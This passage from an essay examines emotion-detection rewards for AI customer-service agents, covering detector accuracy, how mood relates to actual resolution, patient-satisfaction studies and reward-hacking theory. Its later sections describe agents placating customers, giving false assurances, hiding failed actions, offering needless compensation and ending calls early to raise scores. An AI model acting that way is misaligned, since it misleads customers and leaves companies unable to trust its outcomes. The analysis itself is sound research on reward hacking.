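The researchers took 353 tasks, such as science questions and mathematics problems, and used a speech synthesiser to make four spoken versions of each, 1,412 clips in all. The four versions combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice, while the task and the speaker stayed the same. The researchers then told each model to ignore the content and label the tone of voice as neutral or frustrated.

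Seven of the eight models could detect strong emotion, labeling 73% to 100% of recordings of actors performing intense anger as "frustrated". The eighth did so for 21%. But when the words were neutral and the voice was mildly frustrated, no model chose "frustrated" for more than 3.1% of clips. The models chose it for 40% to 75% of clips with frustrated words in a calm voice, even though they were instructed to judge only the voice.

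People could hear the frustration, though not very clearly. Ten listeners heard 15-second excerpts and labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, so they were right 65.3% of the time. The models were right 48% to 50% of the time on the same excerpts, which is about as accurate as guessing.

Luo and colleagues also ran two specialised emotion detectors on the clips. One scores arousal (how agitated a voice sounds) separately from valence. It gave the frustrated voice a higher arousal score in 76% of the pairs. But its average valence score rose slightly, from 0.494 for the neutral voice to 0.499 for the frustrated one, when it should have fallen. An agent rewarded for that valence score would not have been penalised for frustrating these speakers. The other detector sorts voices into emotion categories, and its top label was "neutral" for 82% of the frustrated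 clips.

Further training might correct this weakness. The researchers could examine the internal processing of the two models with publicly available weights. At an early stage of the audio processing, a simple classifier could pick out the frustrated voice in 67% and 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. By the point where the models produce their answers, the figures had fallen to 61% and 54%. The models therefore take in some information about the voice but mostly fail to use it. Three models did respond more to an agitated voice when the words were also frustrated.

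This experiment is limited by its use of synthetic voices, because real callers may sound different. Nobody in the recordings felt frustrated, so the standard is again what listeners perceive. The gap between strong and mild emotion still matters for customer service. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that people's frustration with machines is quieter and less intense than acted anger, so a detector that does well on actors may do much worse on callers. They also cite evidence that a user's tone helps predict satisfaction with voice assistants beyond what the words reveal. The call-centre detectors in their review combine tone with wording and events in the dialogue, which is a sensible precaution because the voice alone is a weak signal.

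### Text

A chat agent has only the customer's words, but these can convey a lot of what labellers respond to. Heusser and colleagues' text model reached 70.9% accuracy on the actors' dialogues, and adding sound raised this by less than three percentage points. Their best model reached 69.5% on tweets that annotators had sorted into positive, neutral and negative, compared with the 48.3% it would have scored by labelling every tweet neutral.

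Customers may not put their feelings into their messages, so a model can misjudge them even though language models understand meaning far better than they did in 2019. Someone who writes "Thanks for your help, I'll wait for the refund then" could be satisfied, resigned, or about to switch to a competitor. An annotator sees the same sentence and has to guess too. A model that always matches the annotator's guess will repeat the annotator's mistakes, and politeness will tend to make customers look happier than they are.

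Irritated customers often don't use obviously angry words. Luo and colleagues cite a study of service dialogues in which keyword rules found only a small fraction of users' frustration. Sarcasm can also mislead a detector that scores individual words. It may count "Brilliant, only the third time this week" as positive because "brilliant" is usually praise. A language model that has also processed the two earlier complaints is much more likely to interpret the remark correctly. Tone of voice should help on the phone, but other research that Luo and colleagues cite found that voice models tend to follow the words when words and tone conflict.

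A short message such as "ok" reveals almost nothing by itself, so a detector has to rely on the rest of the conversation. People also use context. In the study of professional actors, participants judged the emotions in the photographs differently when they also knew the scenario. But when detected emotion is used as a reward, the agent has written much of the context. If the agent has just said that the refund is on its way, a detector could plausibly interpret "ok" as relief, whether or not anyone has sent the money. The agent would then influence its own score without changing how the customer feels.

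### Differences between customers

A detector can perform well on average and still be wrong about particular groups. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, women and men reported similar joy during the joyful clips, but the software gave women higher scores for positive expression. During the sad clips, women reported more sadness than men, but their faces showed no corresponding difference. The same score can therefore reflect different feelings in men and women, and the size of the difference depends on the emotion.

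The shape of a face can cause errors too. Choi and colleagues excluded seven of their 158 original participants because the software's readings were implausibly high. They checked the high readings by hand and found that eyebrow shape or makeup could make a face register as sad, naturally large eyes could register as fear, and the resting shape of the lips could register as disgust. A company would have to notice such errors first, and unlike researchers, it can't simply exclude the people affected.

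Culture affects both how people express emotions and how observers interpret them. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, found that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were broadly consistent across cultures, but their intensity and frequency varied. East Asian participants in particular tended to be less expressive. Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on Americans made worse predictions for Japanese participants than a model trained on Japanese participants, and vice versa. Adjusting for the typical intensity of expression in each country removed much of this gap. Only 61 people took the Japanese survey, though, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

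Observers agree about what some facial expressions mean, but not others. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identifies 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings in at least one country or language. Expressions for 12 emotions, including anger, boredom and joy, had matching meanings in all six countries studied. Agreement about what a face appears to mean doesn't establish what the person felt.

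Using only valence, as Feng and colleagues do, may only partly avoid the problem. Valence is easier to detect than specific emotions, but it may not mean quite the same thing everywhere. Barrett and colleagues report that people in several small, remote societies could reliably tell pleasant from unpleasant expressions, even when they did not identify the specific emotions that Western researchers expected. Choi and colleagues' software also agreed better with the human rater about valence than about individual negative emotions. But Cowen and colleagues found that English and Japanese speakers' ratings of the videos had a correlation of 0.74 for valence, compared with over 0.9 for many specific emotions.

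Evidence is mixed on whether older adults' facial expressions differ from those of younger adults. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* lists many studies that found no difference, some that found less intense expressions in older people, and others that found more intense ones. Barrett and colleagues see at best weak evidence that people blind from birth produce the predicted expressions, so a detector built around those expressions may be less accurate for them.

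Transcription is another possible source of unequal errors. When Heusser and colleagues simulated a transcript with 6% of the words wrong, the accuracy of their combined detector fell from 73.5% to 71.4%. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents than with others, so callers whose accents it transcribes less accurately would probably also receive less accurate emotion scores.

How these differences affect training depends on the reward. Suppose a customer's eyebrows make every reading 0.3 too low. A reward for the level of emotion would penalise the agent at every turn with that customer, while a reward for the change in emotion would not, because the error cancels when the software subtracts one reading from the next. Differences in how strongly people show emotion don't cancel. If two customers' moods improve equally but one shows it half as much, the agent earns half the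 reward for helping that customer. Training would then put more weight on whatever pleases expressive people. Cowen and colleagues' adjustment by country could reduce the bias, but a company would have to know each customer's background and assume the customer was typical of it.

### Random errors and errors the agent can influence

A detector doesn't have to be right about every customer to be useful in training, because some kinds of error average out over many conversations. To separate these from the others, write the detector's score as:

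s = m + b(a) + ε

Here m is the customer's real mood, and b(a) is any error that depends on the agent's reply a. The last term, ε, is random error that doesn't depend on the reply and averages zero. It can lower a good reply's score or raise a bad reply's score, but these errors cancel out in the long run.

Random error mainly increases the time needed to find out which reply is better. Suppose one reply improves customers' moods by 0.1 more than another, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 200 conversations with each reply, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is 0.5 × √(2/200) = 0.05, or half the real difference, which is just about enough to tell which reply is better. If the random error doubles, the same confidence requires 800 conversations with each reply, which is expensive but possible for a large company.

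Cowen and colleagues' results suggest that averaging even 10 reactions can help a lot. A single American's reaction to a video captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. By their formula, the average of 10 reactions would capture about 63%, and the average of 50 about 89%. In Japan, one reaction captured only 3.1%, but the average of 50 would capture about 62%. So the weak relationship between one face and one feeling is not by itself a decisive objection to an emotion reward.

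A detector that often misses an emotion also weakens the signal without reversing it, as long as it misses the emotion equally often after every reply. If a reply changes the share of customers who are frustrated, then:

change in share flagged = (hit rate − false alarm rate) × change in share frustrated

The hit rate is the share of frustrated customers the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of other customers it flags. For the human listeners in Luo and colleagues' experiment, these were 56% and 25%, a difference of 31 points. If a reply kept 10 in every 100 customers from sounding frustrated, the share flagged would fall by 3.1 points. For the voice models, with neutral wording, the two rates differed by at most 1.1 points, so the same improvement would reduce the share flagged by at most about 0.1 points. Training would need a very large number of conversations to pick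 up such a small effect.

Switching from frustrated to neutral wording reduced the share of clips that the models flagged by 41 to 75 percentage points, averaged over the two voices. If a reply got 10 in every 100 customers to phrase things more neutrally while they remained just as irritated, the share flagged would fall by 4 to 7.5 points. Real customers often express frustration in words too, so a reward from such a detector would have some use. But the agent would get far more reward for changing what customers say than for changing how they sound.

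This is the kind of error that b(a) represents, and more data can't remove it. Suppose the detector scores a customer 0.3 too high whenever they say "thank you", and the algorithm is choosing between two replies. The first fixes more problems and improves customers' real mood by 0.1 more on average. The second ends with a friendly question that prompts an extra 50 customers in every 100 to say "thank you", which adds 0.15 to its average score. The second reply therefore scores 0.05 higher, although it is less helpful. After a few conversations, the algorithm might still choose the better reply by chance, but after thousands it will reliably choose the worse one.

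Training can also make a rare detector error common. A company might test its detector on ordinary calls and find that customers' polite phrases mislead it in only 2% of calls. If those calls receive higher rewards than others, the agent learns to give the replies that tend to produce the error, which may then affect a large share of calls. Because the company tested the detector on conversations with the old agent, it would have to test it again on conversations with the new one, and ask those customers how they felt, to find out whether the score still reflects their feelings.

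## Does a happier customer have a solved problem?

Even a perfect emotion detector couldn't distinguish a refund that is on its way from one the agent has falsely promised, because a customer's mood at the end of a conversation depends on what the customer believes.

Customers can more easily tell whether some problems are solved. A customer whose new password doesn't work finds out within a minute, and irritation in their next message is good evidence that the problem remains. Mood should therefore track resolution closely for some requests and hardly at all for others.

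The most direct test would record how customers felt at the end of a conversation and check weeks later whether their problems had stayed solved. Most of the studies below are less direct because they use satisfaction ratings rather than emotions. Those with the longest follow-up come from medicine and teaching.

### Four combinations of mood and outcome

The table gives an example of each combination, with invented counts for 1,000 conversations.

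| | Problem solved | Problem not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pleased | The agent resets a customer's router, and the connection comes back during the chat (560) | The agent confirms a new flight and the customer thanks it, but the booking system never saved the change (120) |
| Customer displeased | The agent traces a lost parcel, which arrives the day after the birthday it was meant for (140) | The agent asks for the same order number three times and never finds the order (180) |

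With these numbers, 82% of the pleased customers have a solved problem, compared with 44% of the displeased ones. The correlation between mood and resolution is 0.39, so mood would give a manager a rough idea of how the service is doing. But a company that counted every pleased customer as a success would overlook 120 failures, and those customers would have no reason to complain yet.

The customer with the late parcel is angry at the company, and the agent can solve the problem without changing that. The meta-analysis *Customers’ emotions in service failure and recovery* (Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova, 2020) describes customers as likely to get "emotional twice", once when the service fails and again when the company tries to put it right. A mood score at the end of the conversation mixes the two reactions. Rewarding the agent for the change in mood corrects only for the anger the customer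 arrived with.

Correct refusals don't fit the table well. A customer who demands a refund outside the company rules may leave unhappy and without the money, even though the agent did its job. Both a mood score and a simple count of solved problems would penalise the agent for refusing.

### What predicts a customer's rating

Customers usually rate a whole conversation, so a company that wants to know when the service went wrong has to estimate satisfaction turn by turn. Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, did this for a commercial system that handled refunds, receipts and similar requests. Their estimator assigns each turn an increase or decrease in satisfaction and adds these up:

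satisfaction after turn t = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ

Liang and colleagues trained the estimator on pairs of conversations, one that had satisfied the customer and one that hadn't. The estimator received a reward of +1 if it gave the satisfying conversation the higher total and −1 if it didn't. They used reinforcement learning only to train the estimator and left retraining the service agent to future work.

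The data consisted of 1,294 conversations, 840 of them satisfying, with 15% set aside for testing. The estimator ranked a satisfying conversation above a dissatisfying one 85.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the words of the conversation, the figure fell only to 82.6%. It fell further, to 78.3%, without the feature for what the customer wanted, and to 79.1% without the number of other customers who had asked the same question. A plausible explanation is that the system handled some requests much better than others. An agent doesn't choose its requests, so some of the satisfaction in a reward may reflect which ones it happened to receive.

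Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, predicted users' ratings from the course of a conversation instead of its content. They used about 2,100 conversations that people had with a general AI assistant and rated on a five-point scale. Software converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that messages about similar things had similar lists. They then measured how much the assistant repeated itself, how far it drifted from the user's stated goal, and how long the pauses were.

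A model using only these measurements picked the higher-rated of two conversations 68.2% of the time. A language model given the full transcript did so 70.0% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80.2%. The gain suggests that pace and repetition contain information about satisfaction that the language model did not extract from the text.

In troubleshooting conversations, ratings were about 0.11 points lower for each extra turn, and repetition was also associated with lower ratings. Users were especially dissatisfied when their requests stayed consistent but the assistant's answers became less relevant. Ratings were highest when a stable conversation followed a poor first answer, and lowest when an erratic conversation followed a good one.

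Gooding and Grefenstette describe their measurements as predictors of successful collaboration, but they measure success only by the user's rating. We can therefore infer little from their 80.2% accuracy about how often a problem was solved. They also didn't train an assistant on the score. An agent rewarded for short conversations without repetition could get a higher reward by fixing the router sooner, or by ending the chat before the customer has checked whether it works.

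### What customers can and cannot see

Customers sometimes know things about a failure that no automated check detects. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer or asked for clarification. Two language models tried to improve the answers, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller one fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without.

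When only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger language model acting as judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These percentages are uncertain because the automated check of whether an answer was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experiment is still a good reason not to ignore displeased users, but the improvement came from what they said was wrong, and a valence score would discard most of that.

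Other failures only show up much later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied an example at the US Air Force Academy, using records of 10,534 students. The academy assigns students to professors at random. Everyone in the introductory calculus course takes the same exams, and the professors grade them jointly, so neither stronger students nor lenient marking can easily explain a professor's results. The students must then take more advanced courses that rely on calculus, so Carrell and West could estimate each professor's effect on scores in both the introductory course and the later ones.

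Professors' rankings in student ratings correlated at 0.36 with their rankings for students' results in the current course, but at −0.31 with their rankings for results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst later on had the sixth-best ratings. Students seem to have rewarded how well the current course was going, which they could observe. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught closely to the exam, which they had in advance, while more experienced professors covered the subject more broadly. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

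The negative correlation is less certain than the random assignment might suggest. Professors' effects on later scores were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 1 for students' own scores. All six rating questions that Carrell and West report had a negative relationship with later results, but only three of these relationships were significant at the 5% level. An earlier version by Carrell and West, which covered all subjects, concluded only that ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement. The safest reading is that students' ratings contained little useful information about lasting learning, and that in calculus higher ratings may have gone with less of it.

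### Refusals that are correct

Doctors regularly have to refuse antibiotics to people with colds. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) examined 47,695 rated video appointments for upper respiratory infections and bronchitis. They excluded patients with other conditions that might justify an antibiotic, so every antibiotic in their data was probably unnecessary.

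| Patient received | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another prescription | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues found that the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high when patients got an antibiotic as when they got no prescription, after adjusting for diagnosis, appointment length and other differences. Nobody assigned the prescriptions at random, so some of this difference may have another cause.

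Most patients were happy without an antibiotic, which suggests that a good explanation can make a refusal acceptable. The clinicians had been trained to explain why an antibiotic wouldn't help. They prescribed far fewer antibiotics than published rates for telemedicine, and the difference in ratings was smaller than in earlier research. Kambam and colleagues think the training may have contributed, but they had no untrained group for comparison.

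The reaction to a refusal also depends on what the person wanted. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, 95% of patients were satisfied. Only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they didn't get them. An agent's score for the same correct refusal would likewise depend on whether the customer had expected a refund or was just asking.

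### The service recovery paradox

Some marketing researchers believe that customers can be more satisfied after a company fixes a mistake than if nothing had gone wrong. They call this the service recovery paradox. The usual explanation is that a failure lowers customers' expectations, so an excellent remedy pleasantly surprises them. A hotel that loses a booking and then offers a suite might get a better rating than one that had the room ready.

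If the effect were large, a customer's happiness would be a misleading measure of good service, and rewarding it could even encourage an agent to cause trouble. If the agent were rewarded for the change in the customer's mood, without discounting, it would earn more by making a mistake and repairing it whenever that left the customer happier than faultless service would have.

de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined 21 studies that had tested the idea. They found a significant positive effect on satisfaction, but none on customers' intention to buy again, on what they told other people, or on the company's image. The result for satisfaction varied with the design of the study, the type of business, and whether the participants were students. So the paradox has some support as a claim about how satisfied customers feel, but little as a claim about loyalty.

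In *The service recovery paradox*, Michel and Meuter (2008) used more than 11,000 interviews with bank customers about real encounters and found that the effect was statistically significant but not very large. Recoveries good enough to produce it were very rare. Privacy rules prevented them from checking whether those customers stayed with the bank. Other research that de Matos and colleagues discuss suggests that the paradox is more likely after a minor failure and less likely after a second one. Making mistakes on purpose is therefore a poor strategy for a company, although the users in Gooding and Grefenstette's data seemed to appreciate a good recovery.

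### Satisfied patients and mortality

The best-known warning about satisfaction comes from medicine. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who rated their health care and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time. The study compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, health, earlier medical spending and other factors.

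In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and 8.8% higher medical spending. Fenton and colleagues also tracked deaths among 36,428 participants for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and sometimes cause harm. Seriously ill patients might also rate their doctors more highly because they depend on them more, which would produce the same correlation without any harm from treatment. But the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and the extra risk rose to 44% when Fenton and colleagues excluded people who were in poor health and had several chronic diseases.

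In *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015) argues that illness is still the better explanation. He finds the estimate implausibly large, since it would make a good experience with a doctor more dangerous than a major chronic disease. He draws on *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, which reanalyzed the same survey and separated deaths that medical care can prevent from those it can't. Satisfaction was significantly linked only to deaths that care can't prevent. The link also came mainly from one question, on whether doctors spent enough time with the patient, and doctors would naturally spend more time with someone who is dying.

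This comparison is less decisive than it seems. The most satisfied patients had a similar extra risk of deaths that care can't prevent (26%) and deaths that it can (23%). Only about 270 of the 1,287 deaths (21%) were of the preventable kind, so the analysis had little chance of detecting a 23% increase. More than half of the patients had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale a year later, which is a more serious problem for Fenton and colleagues' interpretation. Patients in the top quarter both times had only a 9% higher risk than those in the bottom quarter both times, a difference that could easily be chance.

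A larger follow-up, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), included 92,952 people. The most satisfied quarter had a 57% higher risk of dying, but the link appeared only after adjustment for health status and was significant only in women. It is hard to see why unnecessary treatment would harm only women. The researchers suggest that something about the most satisfied women may explain the result.

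Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They estimated how often the patients of 100,743 primary care doctors and other professionals received any of eight services that usually have no benefit, such as scans for ordinary back pain. They took the ratings from a separate sample of the same professionals' patients, so one patient's illness couldn't easily raise both figures. Waiting times were worse where unnecessary care was more common, but on the other ratings the largest gap between any two of ten groups was 0.058 points on a 10-point scale.

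Other evidence links satisfaction with better results. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* reports that patients who were more satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return within 30 days. Such a return is roughly the medical equivalent of a repeat call. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* found higher death rates in counties whose medical facilities had lower ratings, but comparing whole counties can't establish the cause.

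The evidence suggests that patient satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the quality of treatment, though it doesn't justify the claim that satisfying patients kills them. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little or no correlation between satisfaction and quality. In Sanghavi and colleagues' study, patients gave almost the same ratings regardless of how much of their care was unnecessary.

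### From doctors and professors to trained agents

Sanghavi and colleagues found that doctors whose patients received more unnecessary care didn't get better ratings. This result is less reassuring for agents than for doctors, because most of those doctors were probably not searching for whatever would raise their score. A doctor has a professional duty to patients and many reasons to refuse a useless drug. Ratings are only a small part of what the doctor cares about, while an agent trained purely on ratings would have no other goal.

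Incentives seem to affect people too. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which physicians whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced scans for acute back pain. But doctors get little feedback to learn from, whereas an agent in training receives a score for every conversation. In the international cough study, clinicians were barely better than chance at guessing which patients were satisfied.

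From the published counts, the average appointment rating was 4.97 out of 5 with an antibiotic and 4.83 with no prescription. Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences are meaningful, and for an individual doctor they may not be. But given how much the ratings varied, about 120 rated appointments of each kind would be enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the prescription caused the whole difference, training on these ratings would favour the unnecessary antibiotic unless another part of the reward counted against it.

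Training can also weaken the correlation that made mood look useful. In the invented figures above, the agent pleases 40% of the customers whose problems it doesn't solve. If it learned to please 80% of them, the number of pleased customers would rise from 680 to 800, but the number of solved problems would stay the same. Pleased and displeased customers would then be equally likely to have a solved problem, so even a perfect emotion detector would provide no information about resolution.

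In some ways, companies can check outcomes more easily than hospitals and universities can. A refund normally arrives within days, and the company's own records can often confirm the payment, whereas Fenton and colleagues had to follow patients for years. A company can also assign callers at random to two versions of an agent, much as the academy assigned students to professors. It could then check whether the version with happier callers also left fewer callers with the same problem a month later.

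## Why could placating earn more reward than solving?

An apology can raise an emotion score in one sentence. Finding a missing refund can raise it too, but may take several searches, a question the customer can't answer and a payment that fails at the first attempt. Whether this difference in effort moves the agent towards placating depends on a few quantities that we can set out in a small model.

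### A model of the agent's effort

Suppose the agent can take eight steps before the customer loses patience. A step might be a search of the company's records, a question or a kind remark. The agent spends x steps on solving the problem and y on soothing the customer. It spends the remaining z steps on replies that raise the score only by misleading the detector, such as a friendly question that prompts a "thank you". With invented numbers, the expected gain in the emotion score is:

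gain = 0.3·v·√x + 0.2·√y + 0.1·√z, where x + y + z = 8

Because of the square roots, each extra step of the same kind achieves less than the one before. The agent's chance of solving the problem is 0.3√x, so four steps give it a 60% chance and all eight give it 85%. A solution raises the customer's mood by one point only if the customer can see it before the conversation ends, and v is the share of customers who can. Random detector errors average out over many conversations, so the formula omits them.

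The three activities take different numbers of steps to earn the same reward. To raise the expected score by 0.2, the agent needs one step of soothing or four steps of misleading the detector. Solving takes less than half a step if every customer sees the result, almost two steps if half of them do, and about eleven if only one in five does, which is more than the agent has in the whole conversation.

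Training pushes the agent towards the split with the largest gain. With these square roots, the best number of steps for each activity is proportional to the square of its coefficient, which gives a ratio of 0.09v² to 0.04 to 0.01.

| Customers who can see the result | Steps on solving | Steps on soothing | Steps on misleading the detector | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 68% |
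| 50% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 22% |

A password reset belongs in the top row, and a refund that takes five days to arrive belongs near the bottom. If the company could verify solutions itself and add one point of reward for each one, whether or not the customer could see it, the agent in the bottom row would solve 72% of problems instead of 22%.

The weakest assumption here is that the activities compete for steps. A language model can apologise and release a payment in the same reply with very little extra effort. But some replies exclude each other, since an agent can't tell a customer both that the payment failed and that it is on its way. The agent also learns only from differences in reward. With group relative policy optimization, if the agent solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, about 66% of groups of four conversations contain no solution. Within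 those groups, the agent can learn only from differences in soothing and error.

### Paying workers for one task among several

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of this kind of pay feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

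Their clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a home. The builder divides attention between a task the owner can measure, such as finishing on time, and one the owner can't, such as attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner should pay a fixed fee, with no bonus for punctuality, under these conditions:

- The builder's effort cost depends only on the total attention given to both tasks, and each further unit of attention costs more than the last.
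- The builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, and doesn't mind how to divide it.
- The measurement depends only on the measured task, apart from random error.
- More attention to either task makes the job more valuable, but the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured task gets no attention.
- Any bonus is a constant rate per unit of measured performance.

Under these conditions, even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes the builder focus only on punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. The usual reason in economics for limiting bonuses is that workers dislike financial risk, but this result holds even if the builder doesn't mind it.

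Holmstrom and Milgrom give courtesy as an example of what the owner can't measure. An emotion reward instead measures something close to courtesy and leaves the repair unmeasured. The willing builder is like a language model that already tries to solve problems before emotion training. But the condition on measurement usually fails in customer service, because a customer's mood partly depends on whether the agent solved the problem. The condition holds only when v is zero, and then the effort model also predicts no effort on solving. The theorem is therefore a good argument against emotion rewards when customers can't see the outcome, but a weaker one when they can, as with password resets.

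*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the lesson to AI, warning that rewarding only the measurable task may make an agent worse at the unmeasurable one. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and argue that this is inevitable. In their model, an agent behaves as if each quality of its work had the following value:

value of a scored quality = λr + (1 − λ)w
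value of an unscored quality = (1 − λ)w

Here w is what the quality is worth to the company, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is how strongly the reward drives the agent's behaviour, from 0 to 1. Suppose solving is worth 1 to the company and pleasantness 0.5, while the reward gives pleasantness a weight of 1 and ignores solving. With λ at 0.5, the agent behaves as if solving were worth 0.5 and pleasantness 0.75, so it puts pleasantness ahead of solving, the reverse of the company's priorities. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with users, in much the same way.

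The inevitability depends on two assumptions, that effort is limited and that effort on one quality never makes another easier to achieve. Anyone who thinks that calming a customer helps the agent solve the problem would reject the second.

### When an agent can hack a score

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact test for whether a proxy leaves room for reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent could follow some pair of policies π and π′ for which:

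J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can raise the proxy while making the real outcome worse. In the refund call, switching from the honest agent's policy to the dishonest agent's does this when the reward is the level of the customer's mood.

A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because raising the score can never reduce the number of clean rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Omissions are safe only if all the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing the score includes. An emotion score can omit whether the refund arrives, which is usually the most important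 part.

Their main theorem applies to environments with a finite number of situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. If the agent can follow any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. If the agent must instead choose from a finite list of policies, at least two of which lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank them all equally. This result doesn't imply that an emotion score is such a proxy.

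No emotion score, repeat-contact rate or survey rating could rank every possible agent exactly as resolution does, so the theorem is a reason for caution about proxies in general. Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, because training may never reach the harmful policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, which starts from a base policy, such as the company's existing agent. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces an agent that earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the existing agent solves 60% of problems. In the effort model, emotion training raises this to 68% if every customer can see the result. By this definition that isn't reward hacking, even though the agent spends time misleading the detector. If only half the customers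 can see the result, the trained agent solves 47% of problems, which is reward hacking.

### What an agent could learn

The table lists behaviours that an emotion reward could reinforce. "Observed" means researchers have found the behaviour in some language model, even if that model was trained on a reward other than emotion.

| Behaviour | Why it could pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and flattery | They soothe immediately and take one sentence | Flattery observed in models trained on people's preferences |
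| Agreeing with the customer | Contradiction annoys people, even when it is correct | Observed in models trained on people's preferences |
| False assurance | The customer's mood improves now, and the promise fails after the last score | Inferred for promises about the future |
| Hiding a failed action | The customer can't see the company's records | Observed in training on simulated users' approval |
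| Needless compensation | Money pleases customers, and the score ignores what it costs | Observed in models without emotion training |
| Avoiding necessary bad news | The news lowers the score now, while its benefit may come later | Inferred |
| Ending at a good moment | No later reaction can lower the score | Inferred |

In the dishonest refund call, an agent rewarded for the final score would earn more reward by ending the call one reply sooner, before the customer became uneasy about the missing reference number.

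Agents with more tools also have more failures to hide. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that each pair of interacting tools adds another. Ten tools that all interact would therefore add at least 55 qualities, 10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs, while the customer's mood remains a single number. The count may exaggerate the difficulty, since a single check that the money arrived can reveal many kinds of failure.

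The evidence on compensation comes from *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,500 simulated complaints built from public exchanges between customers and companies on the social network X. The simulated customer reveals the facts gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The researchers recorded when each agent first offered discretionary compensation and how much of the story the customer had revealed by then.

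Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, made its first offer of compensation in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when it had gathered about 19% of the relevant information. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. Most of the models distinguished serious failures from minor ones and offered more for the serious ones. Ng and colleagues conclude that the models use early compensation as an easy way to close a complaint. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro overall but scored lower on complaint handling.

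These were general-purpose models, so emotion training can't explain the habit. But emotion training could easily strengthen it, because an agent that already offers vouchers early will often earn reward for it. The Meituan team's ceiling on vouchers limits this shortcut.

### Customers who display anger

If the agent's incentives lead it to make better offers to angry customers, customers have a reason to sound angrier than they are. Andrade and Ho (2009), in *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions*, tested this with people who had just received an unfair share of some money. Participants first rated their anger privately, then rated it again knowing that the person who had split the money would see their answer before making them a final offer in a new bargain. They reported more anger the second time.

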